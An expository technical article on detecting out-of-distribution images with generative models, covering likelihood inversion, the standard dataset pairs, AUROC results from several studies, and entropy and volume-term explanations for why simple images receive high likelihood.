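# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs with Generative Models: Why Likelihood Fails and What the Benchmarks Show

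## What an out-of-distribution detector built on a generative model does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different source than the system's training data. Without such a check, a classifier for photographs of food will assign a selfie to one of its food categories. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example along with that of self-driving cars, which should warn the driver and hand over control when they encounter an unfamiliar scene.

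Some detectors use a generative model. Unlike a classifier, which learns only which label goes with which input, a generative model learns the distribution of the training data and can produce new examples that resemble them. Many generative models also give every image a likelihood, a number that measures how well the image fits the learned distribution. On several standard datasets, unfamiliar images get higher likelihood than familiar ones. This is called likelihood inversion, because researchers long expected unfamiliar images to get low likelihood.

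### Three tasks with similar names

Anomaly detection means deciding whether a single input is odd. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, it is a point where the probability density of normal data is at or below some threshold. Examples in the paper include an illegal transaction and an image of a damaged product.

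OOD detection aims to determine whether an input came from the same distribution as the training data, which makes it in-distribution (ID), or from a different one, which makes it OOD. An ID input can still lie in a low-density region, as an image of a rare breed might in a dataset of cats. Benchmarks usually treat one whole dataset as ID and images from another dataset as OOD.

Yang and colleagues use the term more narrowly. In their usage, an OOD input normally belongs to a class absent from the training labels, and the system must reject OOD inputs while still classifying ID inputs correctly. They exempt density-based methods from the classification requirement. They also make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where the system should reject any input that departs from the training distribution, whether or not its class is new.

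Detecting distribution shift means comparing a batch of new data with reference data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) treat this as a two-sample test of the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. They tried batches of 10 to 10,000 images. Detecting a shift is often easier than judging single images, because a difference too small to show in any one image can be obvious in the average of a thousand. But the test applies to the whole batch, so it cannot decide whether a given image is OOD. With a batch of one, as they note, the problem becomes anomaly detection again.

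### The original proposal

The idea of using a density model to screen inputs is older than deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty of showing that neural networks in industry would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of error, described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

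*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) states the rule that later work took from Bishop. The detector fits a density $p(x)$ to the training data, then accepts an input if $p(x)$ is above a chosen threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. One might choose $\lambda$ so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability. The rule is attractive because it needs no labels and no examples of out-of-distribution inputs.

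Infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution's probability, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, and Bishop's rule selects the one made up of the densest points. Ruff and colleagues describe this region in the usual way, as the one with the smallest volume. The rule assumes that the densest points are the most normal, which may not be true for images with thousands of pixel values.

### Four kinds of generative model

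Most of the models below learn by maximum likelihood or something close to it. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log p(x;\theta)$ over the $N$ training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, write out why this is reasonable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model, is approximately

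$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n;\theta) \;-\; H[p^*],$$

where $H[p^*]$ is the entropy of the true distribution. Training cannot change the entropy, so raising the likelihood closes the gap. Note that the objective involves training images only. It places no direct demand on the density anywhere else.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, take the pixel values in a fixed order and predict a distribution for each from those before it. The exact likelihood of the whole image is the product of these conditional probabilities, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. A neural network computes every factor, and training maximises the sum of their logarithms. Generating an image is slow because the model has to produce the values one at a time.

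A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image arises from a short list of hidden variables $z$ with a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian. A decoder network turns $z$ into a distribution over images, and an encoder network produces $q(z\mid x)$, a guess at which $z$ lie behind a given image. The likelihood is an integral over all possible $z$, which nobody can compute for a realistic decoder. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review written for physicists, give the substitute that VAEs maximise, the evidence lower bound:

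$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - D_{KL}[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The bound may be well below the true value, and the gap varies from image to image, so two images with the same true likelihood can get different scores.

Normalizing flows avoid the integral by making the map between images and hidden variables invertible. An image $x$ corresponds to exactly one point $z=f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density:

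$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the density of $z$ under a fixed distribution, typically a standard Gaussian. The second corrects for how $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. In one dimension, if $f(x)=2x$, the density at $x$ is twice the Gaussian density at $2x$. For images, the determinant would generally take far too much computation, so designers restrict $f$. The flows RealNVP and Glow use coupling layers that copy half of the input and scale and shift the other half by amounts computed from the copied half. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of the log scale factors. Training maximises the formula directly, and the likelihood is exact.

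Diffusion models start from noise. During training the programmer corrupts images with varying amounts of random noise, and a network learns, by minimising a squared error, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Repeated small steps in that direction turn pure noise into an image. The training loss is not itself the likelihood of an image, but Duarte and colleagues describe how to recover one. The trained network also defines an ordinary differential equation that carries noise at time 0 to an image at time 1 without any randomness along the way. If $u_t$ is the velocity at time $t$, then

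$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot u_t(x_t)\,dt.$$

To score an image, the detector runs the equation backwards to the image's noise $x_0$ and adds up the divergence of the velocity, a measure of local expansion, along the path. This is exact in theory, but computing it takes many evaluations of the network and introduces some numerical error.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are missing from this list because they provide no usable likelihood. A flow's likelihood is not quite exact for images, because pixel values are whole numbers and a flow models a continuous density. Practitioners therefore add a little random noise to each pixel, and Nalisnick and colleagues show that the resulting objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of a small region around the image.

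### From likelihood to a score

The log-likelihood of an image is the logarithm of the density that the model gives it, or a bound on that logarithm. Since larger images have more pixel values to account for, papers usually report bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

with $D$ the number of pixel values. Lower means more likely. A model that gave all 256 levels of every pixel value equal probability would score exactly 8. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, after training on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.464 on that dataset's test images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this comes to about 10,640 bits per image, and a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension means a density ratio of roughly $2^{307}$. Small gaps in a table of bits per dimension are enormous gaps in density.

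Bits per dimension can serve directly as an OOD score, with high values suggesting that an input is OOD. The usual measure of how well a score separates two datasets is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Suppose three ID images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9, and three OOD images score 3.3, 4.0 and 4.6. The OOD image at 3.3 scores higher than one ID image, and the other two OOD images score higher than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A score that carries no information gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs.

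The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector uses only one, so many papers also report the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, often 95%. This rate depends on which class counts as positive. Yang and colleagues count ID as positive, so their figure is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Other papers count OOD as positive and report the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of OOD images. With the six scores above, a threshold that accepts all three ID images also accepts one of the three OOD images, while a threshold that flags all three OOD images also flags two of the three ID images. The AUROC is 7/9 whichever class counts as positive.

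### Setting the threshold

A detector in use has no OOD examples to tune on, or at least none that represent every input it may receive. The threshold therefore has to come from ID data, preferably images not used in training. Rabanser and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and a split like this is enough. A model fitted on the training images scores the 10,000 validation images, and the threshold goes just above the 9,500th score in ascending order. The remaining 500 validation images score above the threshold, so about 5% of new ID images will cause false alarms.

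A threshold fitted to the training images' scores would be too strict and would reject more than the intended 5%. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, for example, averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on test images, a difference of about 240 bits per image.

This procedure fixes the false-alarm rate, but not the share of OOD images the detector will catch, which depends on where their scores fall relative to the threshold. Ruff and colleagues base the choice of level on the consequences of each kind of error. A stricter threshold suits medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where missing an anomaly can do serious harm, and a looser one suits monitoring systems that process so much data that their operators would otherwise get too many alarms to handle.

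### The standard datasets

Six collections of images account for most of the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Training / test images | Resolution | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28 | 784 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags, greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
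| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs, in colour | about 73,000 / 26,000 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| CelebA | Colour photographs of celebrities' faces | about 163,000 / 20,000, plus 20,000 for validation | 178×218, usually reduced | 3,072 at 32×32 |

The notation A→B denotes a test in which a model trained on dataset A must tell A's test images from images in dataset B. CIFAR-10→SVHN and SVHN→CIFAR-10 therefore use different models, and their results can be quite different. Both datasets in a pair need the same image shape, which is why MNIST often appears with FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and why experimenters shrink CelebA's faces before comparing them with SVHN's house numbers.

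### Changes of content and changes of image quality

Two datasets can differ in what their images depict, which Yang and colleagues call semantic shift, or in how the images look, which they call covariate shift. For a model trained on images of animals and vehicles, a photograph of a lamp is an example of semantic shift, and a blurred or noisy photograph of a horse is an example of covariate shift. The two are never completely separate, because changing what an image depicts also changes its pixels.

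*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tries to separate changes in content from changes in appearance by building two test sets for CIFAR-10. One has new content with a familiar appearance, and the other has familiar content with a changed appearance. The paper checks content with an ensemble of six classifiers and appearance with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The new-content set is much closer to the CIFAR-10 training images by this distance than SVHN is, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10→SVHN therefore mixes both kinds of change, and success on it doesn't show which one the detector responded to. Nothing built into a density model trained without labels makes it especially sensitive to content. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a white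 cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats.

Benchmarks also group OOD datasets by how close they are to the training set. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, classifies a dataset as near-OOD if only its content differs from the training set, and as far-OOD if its visual domain obviously differs too. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs of objects. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping, with MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

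CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but *OODformer* (2021) calls the pair the most challenging near-OOD problem because some of their classes are so similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

The grades are conventions, and some are debatable. *OpenOOD* lists FashionMNIST as near-OOD for MNIST because the backgrounds are similar, although few people would consider clothing similar to handwritten digits. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the 2026 paper follows a split based on how hard the images are to detect, so "near" partly means "difficult". Far-OOD images can also be hard for a generative model to detect. SVHN is far-OOD for CIFAR-10 by every account, yet it is the best-known case in which raw likelihood ranks the two datasets in the wrong order.

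## How raw likelihood performs on the standard dataset pairs

An experiment that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2018 made the misranking of SVHN widely known. They trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then measured the likelihood of MNIST images under the first and SVHN images under the second. Both models assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to their own training data. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

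| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | OOD test images | A single flat shade | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 (black) | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 15.773 |

The gap in average log-likelihood between FashionMNIST and MNIST test images is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits over the 784 values of an image. Between CIFAR-10 and SVHN it is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,302 bits per image. This is nearly fourteen times the gap between CIFAR-10's training and test images. Histograms showed that the whole OOD dataset was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images can't explain the averages.

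The last two columns matter to anyone using such a detector. Random noise scores worse than 8 bits per dimension, which is what a model would score if it treated all pixel levels as equally probable, so raw likelihood catches it easily. But the CIFAR-10 model assigns a blank grey square a far higher likelihood than the average photograph, so the detector would accept it.

The models did learn something specific to their training data. A Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, about 1,020 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 model averaged on the same images. The failure appears when a single model's likelihoods are used to rank images from two datasets.

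Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs, and with the flow RealNVP. Glow trained on CelebA also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. When trained on ImageNet, it assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to the two CIFAR datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN was more likely than CIFAR-10 at every recorded point in training.

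Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10→SVHN inversion for Glow in 2018. Groups led by Alireza Shafaei and Dan Hendrycks also found that PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, was an unreliable outlier detector.

### The same pair in the other direction

Swapping the two datasets removes the inversion. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it assigned lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images, as the original proposal predicts.

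Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured both directions with flow matching, a much newer kind of model in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise to an image. They computed the likelihood with the same differential-equation formula used for diffusion models. They trained a separate model on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. They shrank the CelebA images to 32×32 because enlarging the smaller images would have blurred them, making them easy to distinguish.

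Eight years of progress in generative modelling made little difference to how well raw likelihood detects out-of-distribution inputs. Its AUROC was 0.105 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 0.980 on SVHN→CIFAR-10, then 0.179 on CelebA→SVHN and 0.999 on SVHN→CelebA. It performed at chance on CIFAR-10→CelebA (0.496) and was mediocre on CelebA→CIFAR-10 (0.728).

With an AUROC of 0.105, a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images catches at most about 11% of SVHN images. Each SVHN image it catches has a lower likelihood than at least 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 times the share caught.

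Reversing the rule to flag images with unusually high likelihood would give 0.895 on CIFAR-10→SVHN but 0.020 on SVHN→CIFAR-10, and the detector would then accept random noise. Choosing between the two rules requires knowing what OOD images to expect.

The good results may also be misleading, because SVHN gets the highest likelihood in all three of Bomatter and colleagues' models, whatever the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same with RealNVP on these three datasets. Under the 2026 model trained on CIFAR-10, a random SVHN image has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image in 89.5% of pairs. Training on SVHN raises this only to 98.0%, so most of the apparent success on SVHN→CIFAR-10 would have occurred without training on SVHN. Training matters more between CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where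 a CelebA image has the higher likelihood in about half of all pairs under the CIFAR-10 model and in 73% under the CelebA model.

The pattern extends beyond these three datasets. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested VAEs on more dataset pairs. They estimated each likelihood by importance sampling, which averages over many sampled values of the hidden variables $z$ and comes closer to the true value than the usual lower bound. The VAE trained on FashionMNIST separated it from CIFAR-10 perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The VAE trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.038 on FashionMNIST, 0.081 on SVHN and 0.000 on MNIST. The MNIST score means that handwritten digits practically always received a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs.

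### Damaged photographs

CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, which change the photographs' appearance but not their subjects. Bomatter and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 model on it, pooling mild and severe versions of each corruption.

| Damage | AUROC of raw likelihood |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise | 1.00 each |
| Glass blur | 0.84 |
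| Frost | 0.81 |
| Spatter | 0.77 |
| Snow | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.68 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 |
| Saturation | 0.57 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.40 |
| Fog | 0.33 |
| Defocus and motion blur | 0.26 each |
| Gaussian and zoom blur | 0.20 each |
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 |

The average is 0.59, but hardly any of the individual results are close to it. Likelihood detects all four kinds of added noise almost perfectly, but for eight other kinds of damage it ranks the damaged photographs as more normal than the intact ones. This detector would rate images from an out-of-focus camera as more normal than sharp ones. The damaged photographs still show the same animals and vehicles, so the inversion can occur without a change of content.

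### MNIST and FashionMNIST

FashionMNIST→MNIST is the greyscale counterpart of CIFAR-10→SVHN, and most deep models fail on it in the same way. PixelCNN had an AUROC of 0.074 in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021), and Choi and colleagues' VAE had 0.161. *Sliced Iterative Normalizing Flows* (2020) lists 0.089 for PixelCNN++ and 0.423 for an importance-weighted autoencoder, a VAE trained on a tighter lower bound. All four figures are below chance (0.5), though the importance-weighted autoencoder's is noticeably closer to it.

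For the reverse direction, Nalisnick and colleagues give a histogram instead of an AUROC. Glow trained on MNIST correctly assigned lower likelihood to FashionMNIST images than to MNIST images. As with SVHN, the same dataset, here MNIST, gets the higher likelihood whichever of the pair the model is trained on.

MNIST is a particularly hard test for a model trained on FashionMNIST. Choi and colleagues' VAE failed on MNIST but scored 0.980 on NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, and 0.999 on SVHN. It scored only 0.626 on KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. Anyone who tested raw likelihood only on FashionMNIST→NotMNIST would have concluded that it worked.

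Results for the same pair can also differ widely between models. On FashionMNIST→Omniglot, where the OOD images are handwritten characters from many alphabets, PixelCNN scored 0.361 and the VAE scored 1.000. Image preparation may have contributed to this gap, as well as the models themselves. Omniglot's originals are dark strokes on a light background, and an experimenter may or may not invert them to match FashionMNIST.

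### Whether other flows avoid the inversion

Within a year of the first reports, Just and Ghosal (2019) argued in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* that the problem came from the convolutional networks and coupling layers in the models tested earlier. They instead tried the masked autoregressive flow (MAF), which shifts and scales each pixel value by amounts computed from all the values before it, and the block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF), which replaces the shift and scale with a more flexible function. Both used fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

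Researchers had good reason to expect raw likelihood to work on these pairs, because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A linear boundary in pixel space completely separates MNIST from FashionMNIST. A neural network with only three hidden units correctly classified 99.1% of the SVHN images and 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Just and Ghosal report an AUROC of 1.0 for both a small and a large MAF on CIFAR-10→SVHN. They did not run BNAF on this pair because it would have needed too many parameters. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, the AUROC was 0.918 for the small MAF, 0.735 for the large MAF and 0.5 for BNAF. They write that every model gave the in-distribution test set an average likelihood at least as high as the OOD set, but in their results one version of BNAF averaged higher on MNIST (1,943) than on FashionMNIST (1,906).

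More flexible models also did worse on the greyscale pair, which counts against the idea that better flows will remove the inversion. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, about the simplest density model that accounts for relations between pixels, scored 0.865 on that pair, higher than both the large MAF and BNAF.

The same Gaussian scored 1.0 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, with average log-likelihoods of about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 and −199,300 for SVHN. A Gaussian penalises deviations more heavily in directions where the training data vary less. SVHN's pixel values have a similar mean to CIFAR-10's and vary less overall, so a penalty this large must come from directions in which CIFAR-10 hardly varies. This difference may reflect how the two sets of images were processed more than what they show. The Gaussian also fitted CIFAR-10's test images better than either MAF did, so these MAFs were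 not strong models of photographs.

Just and Ghosal then rotated the data, describing each image by its coordinates along the main directions of variation instead of by its pixels. On FashionMNIST→MNIST this raised BNAF's AUROC from 0.5 to 0.83 and the large MAF's from 0.735 to 0.862, but lowered the small MAF's from 0.918 to 0.843. A rotation doesn't change the true density of any image, so a model that had learned that density exactly would give the same AUROC before and after. These large changes suggest that the results depend heavily on how each network happens to fit the data. Keeping only 100 of the 784 coordinates worked best, with BNAF reaching 0.991 and both MAFs 0.978, but the model then computes the likelihood of a compressed image and ignores the discarded coordinates.

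Later work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson supports part of the argument by showing that RealNVP's design affects the inversion. When they forced the networks inside the coupling layers to pass information through a narrow bottleneck, a model trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. For a model trained on CelebA, the same change narrowed the gap, but SVHN remained slightly more likely than CelebA. Changing which pixels each layer could use to predict which others had similar effects on both pairs.

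Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, however, because PixelCNN and VAEs fail without them. So does Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model, which scored 0.105 on CIFAR-10→SVHN. That model uses a convolutional network, so fully connected networks may still behave differently. Just and Ghosal's results are narrower than their title suggests. MAF avoided the inversion on two pairs, but they tested each pair in only one direction. BNAF, the largest flow they tried on FashionMNIST→MNIST, did no better than chance there.

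### Whether a different prior avoids it

A flow or VAE usually maps all images to a single Gaussian distribution of hidden variables. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) suspected that this causes problems when the data form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A continuous map from one Gaussian to two clusters must also send some points into the gap between them, and OOD images might land there. They replaced the single Gaussian with several widely spaced ones and assigned each training image to one of them in advance, using class labels or a clustering algorithm.

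The new prior corrected the inversion when the models were trained only on the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST. MNIST's average negative log-likelihood rose from 1,648 to 2,822 in the VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 in Glow, so MNIST had a lower likelihood than the clothing. With four classes instead of two, the new prior reduced the inversion but did not reliably remove it.

CIFAR-10 was harder. Kamoi and Kobayashi found even a single class too varied, so they trained on one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. SVHN's likelihood fell, but only slightly in Glow. They report histograms rather than AUROCs for these tests and conclude that the method is difficult to apply to complex data.

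In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (2019), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow with a multimodal prior on the full FashionMNIST dataset, using all the class labels, but the model still gave MNIST higher likelihood than FashionMNIST. The model mapped about 75% of the digits to the region of latent space for sandals, the class with the largest share of black pixels. When they trained the model on MNIST instead, FashionMNIST got lower likelihood, so the usual asymmetry remained with the new prior. Separate clusters seem to help when there are few of them and each contains very similar images, which is not the case in ordinary photograph collections.

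### Results by pair and model

The table lists AUROCs for raw likelihood, except in the Glow column, which shows only which dataset in each pair has the higher likelihood. The Glow results come from Nalisnick and colleagues, the PixelCNN figures from *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, the VAE figures from Choi and colleagues, the flow-matching figures from Bomatter and colleagues, and the last two columns from Just and Ghosal.

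| Pair | Glow (2018) | PixelCNN (2021) | VAE (2021) | Flow matching (2026) | MAF, small / large (2019) | Full-covariance Gaussian (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST→MNIST | inverted | 0.074 | 0.161 | – | 0.918 / 0.735 | 0.865 |
| MNIST→FashionMNIST | correct | – | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | inverted | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | correct | – | – | 0.980 | – | – |
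| CIFAR-10→CelebA | – | 0.602 | 0.428 | 0.496 | – | – |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | – | – | – | 0.728 | – | – |
| CelebA→SVHN | inverted | – | – | 0.179 | – | – |
| SVHN→CelebA | – | – | – | 0.999 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10→FashionMNIST | – | – | 0.038 | – | – | – |
| FashionMNIST→CIFAR-10 | – | – | 1.000 | – | – | – |

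## Why simple images receive high likelihood

Models trained on complex images assign high likelihood to simpler ones, such as MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, blurred photographs and blank grey squares. Part of the explanation is arithmetic and would hold even for a perfect model. The rest concerns what neural networks learn from images, much of which is not specific to the training data.

### Entropy and divergence

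Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion with the identity that justifies maximum-likelihood training, applied to both datasets. Let $P$ be the distribution of ID images, $Q$ the distribution of OOD images, and $p_\theta$ the density of the trained model $M$. The entropy $H(P)$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over images from $P$, where $p$ is their true density. The divergence $D_{KL}(P\|M)$ is the average of $\log p(x)-\log p_\theta(x)$ over the same images. Adding the two removes the true density and leaves the average negative log-likelihood:

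$$-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)] = D_{KL}(P\|M) + H(P).$$

The same holds for $Q$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the average lead of ID images over OOD images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = D_{KL}(Q\|M)-D_{KL}(P\|M)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

Raw likelihood works as a detector only if this quantity is positive. The term $D_{KL}(Q\|M)$ helps because it grows as the OOD images depart from what the model learned. Training also helps by shrinking $D_{KL}(P\|M)$, but it doesn't change either entropy. If the ID images have much higher entropy than the OOD images, the OOD images can have higher average likelihood even under a perfect model.

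Two Gaussians show how large this effect can be. Suppose the ID data follow $N(0,I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The OOD data follow $N(0,0.25I)$, with the same centre and half the standard deviation in every direction. The model is perfect, so $D_{KL}(P\|M)=0$. The other terms are

$$D_{KL}(Q\|P)=\tfrac{3072}{2}\,(0.25-1-\ln 0.25)\approx 977,$$

$$H(Q)-H(P)=\tfrac{3072}{2}\,\ln 0.25\approx -2{,}129,$$

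in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The sum is −1,152, so the OOD data win by 1,152 nats, or 0.54 bits per dimension. That is about half the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

The inversion disappears when the narrow Gaussian is the ID distribution and the wide one is OOD. Under a perfect model of the narrow Gaussian, the divergence term is about 2,479 nats and the entropy difference becomes +2,129 nats, so the average log-likelihood of ID data is 4,608 nats higher than that of OOD data. Real datasets show the same asymmetry. Likelihood fails to detect SVHN as OOD when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, but it does detect CIFAR-10 when the model is trained on SVHN.

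A higher average log-likelihood for OOD images doesn't guarantee that most of them score higher than most ID images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If $\mu$ is the mean log-likelihood of the OOD data minus that of the ID data, and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\mu$ is 1,152 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.88% and the AUROC is at most 0.0012.

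Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. They infer from CIFAR-10's greater visual complexity that it has higher entropy than SVHN. The published Glow averages allow a rough check, because a model's average bits per dimension on its own dataset equals that dataset's entropy plus the model's misfit. If Glow fits each dataset about equally well, differences between the averages approximate differences in entropy.

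| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10→SVHN | FashionMNIST→MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ID test images, model trained on ID | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD test images, model trained on OOD | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Approximate entropy gap | 1.407 | 1.696 |
| OOD test images, model trained on ID | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Extra cost of using the wrong model | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| Net lead of the OOD images | 1.075 | 1.125 |

On these figures, the entropy gap is three to four times as large as the penalty for being unfamiliar. That penalty is surprisingly small. A Glow model trained only on images of animals and vehicles assigns images of house numbers almost as high a likelihood as a Glow trained on house numbers does.

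A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would not assign higher likelihood to SVHN if the two distributions did not overlap. Its density would be zero wherever CIFAR-10 images never occur, so $D_{KL}(Q\|M)$ would be infinite for SVHN and no entropy gap could outweigh it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that the finite values seen in practice suggest that poor model fit is part of the problem. Their identity explains why simple data have an advantage, but the small divergence must be due to the models.

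### The volume term

Nalisnick and colleagues separately plotted the two terms of the log-likelihood for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent density and the log-determinant (or volume term). SVHN's latent density was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, as a detector would need, but its volume term was so much higher that SVHN's total log-likelihood was also higher.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that the volume term also determines how images rank within CIFAR-10. Glow's likelihood had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term but only 0.588 with the latent density, where 1 means two scores rank the images identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre, so the latent density varies little between images.

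Removing the volume term does not necessarily prevent the inversion. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a Glow whose coupling layers shift pixel values but never scale them. Its volume term depends only on the layers that mix colour channels, so it is the same for every image. SVHN still had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own training images, and that difference must have come from the latent density. Which term causes the inversion depends on the architecture, so a detector that drops only one of them may still be affected.

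### Means and variances

Nalisnick and colleagues then asked when OOD data should beat ID data under such a model. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$ and assumed that both datasets have $x_0$ as their mean. Most terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\},$$

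where $\nabla^2$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, and the $\Sigma$s are the covariance matrices. If the log-density falls away from $x_0$ in every direction, like a hill around its summit, a dataset with less variance stays nearer the summit and gets higher likelihood. For the two Gaussians above the formula is exact: the curvature is $-I$, the covariance difference is $-0.75I$, and half the trace is 1,152.

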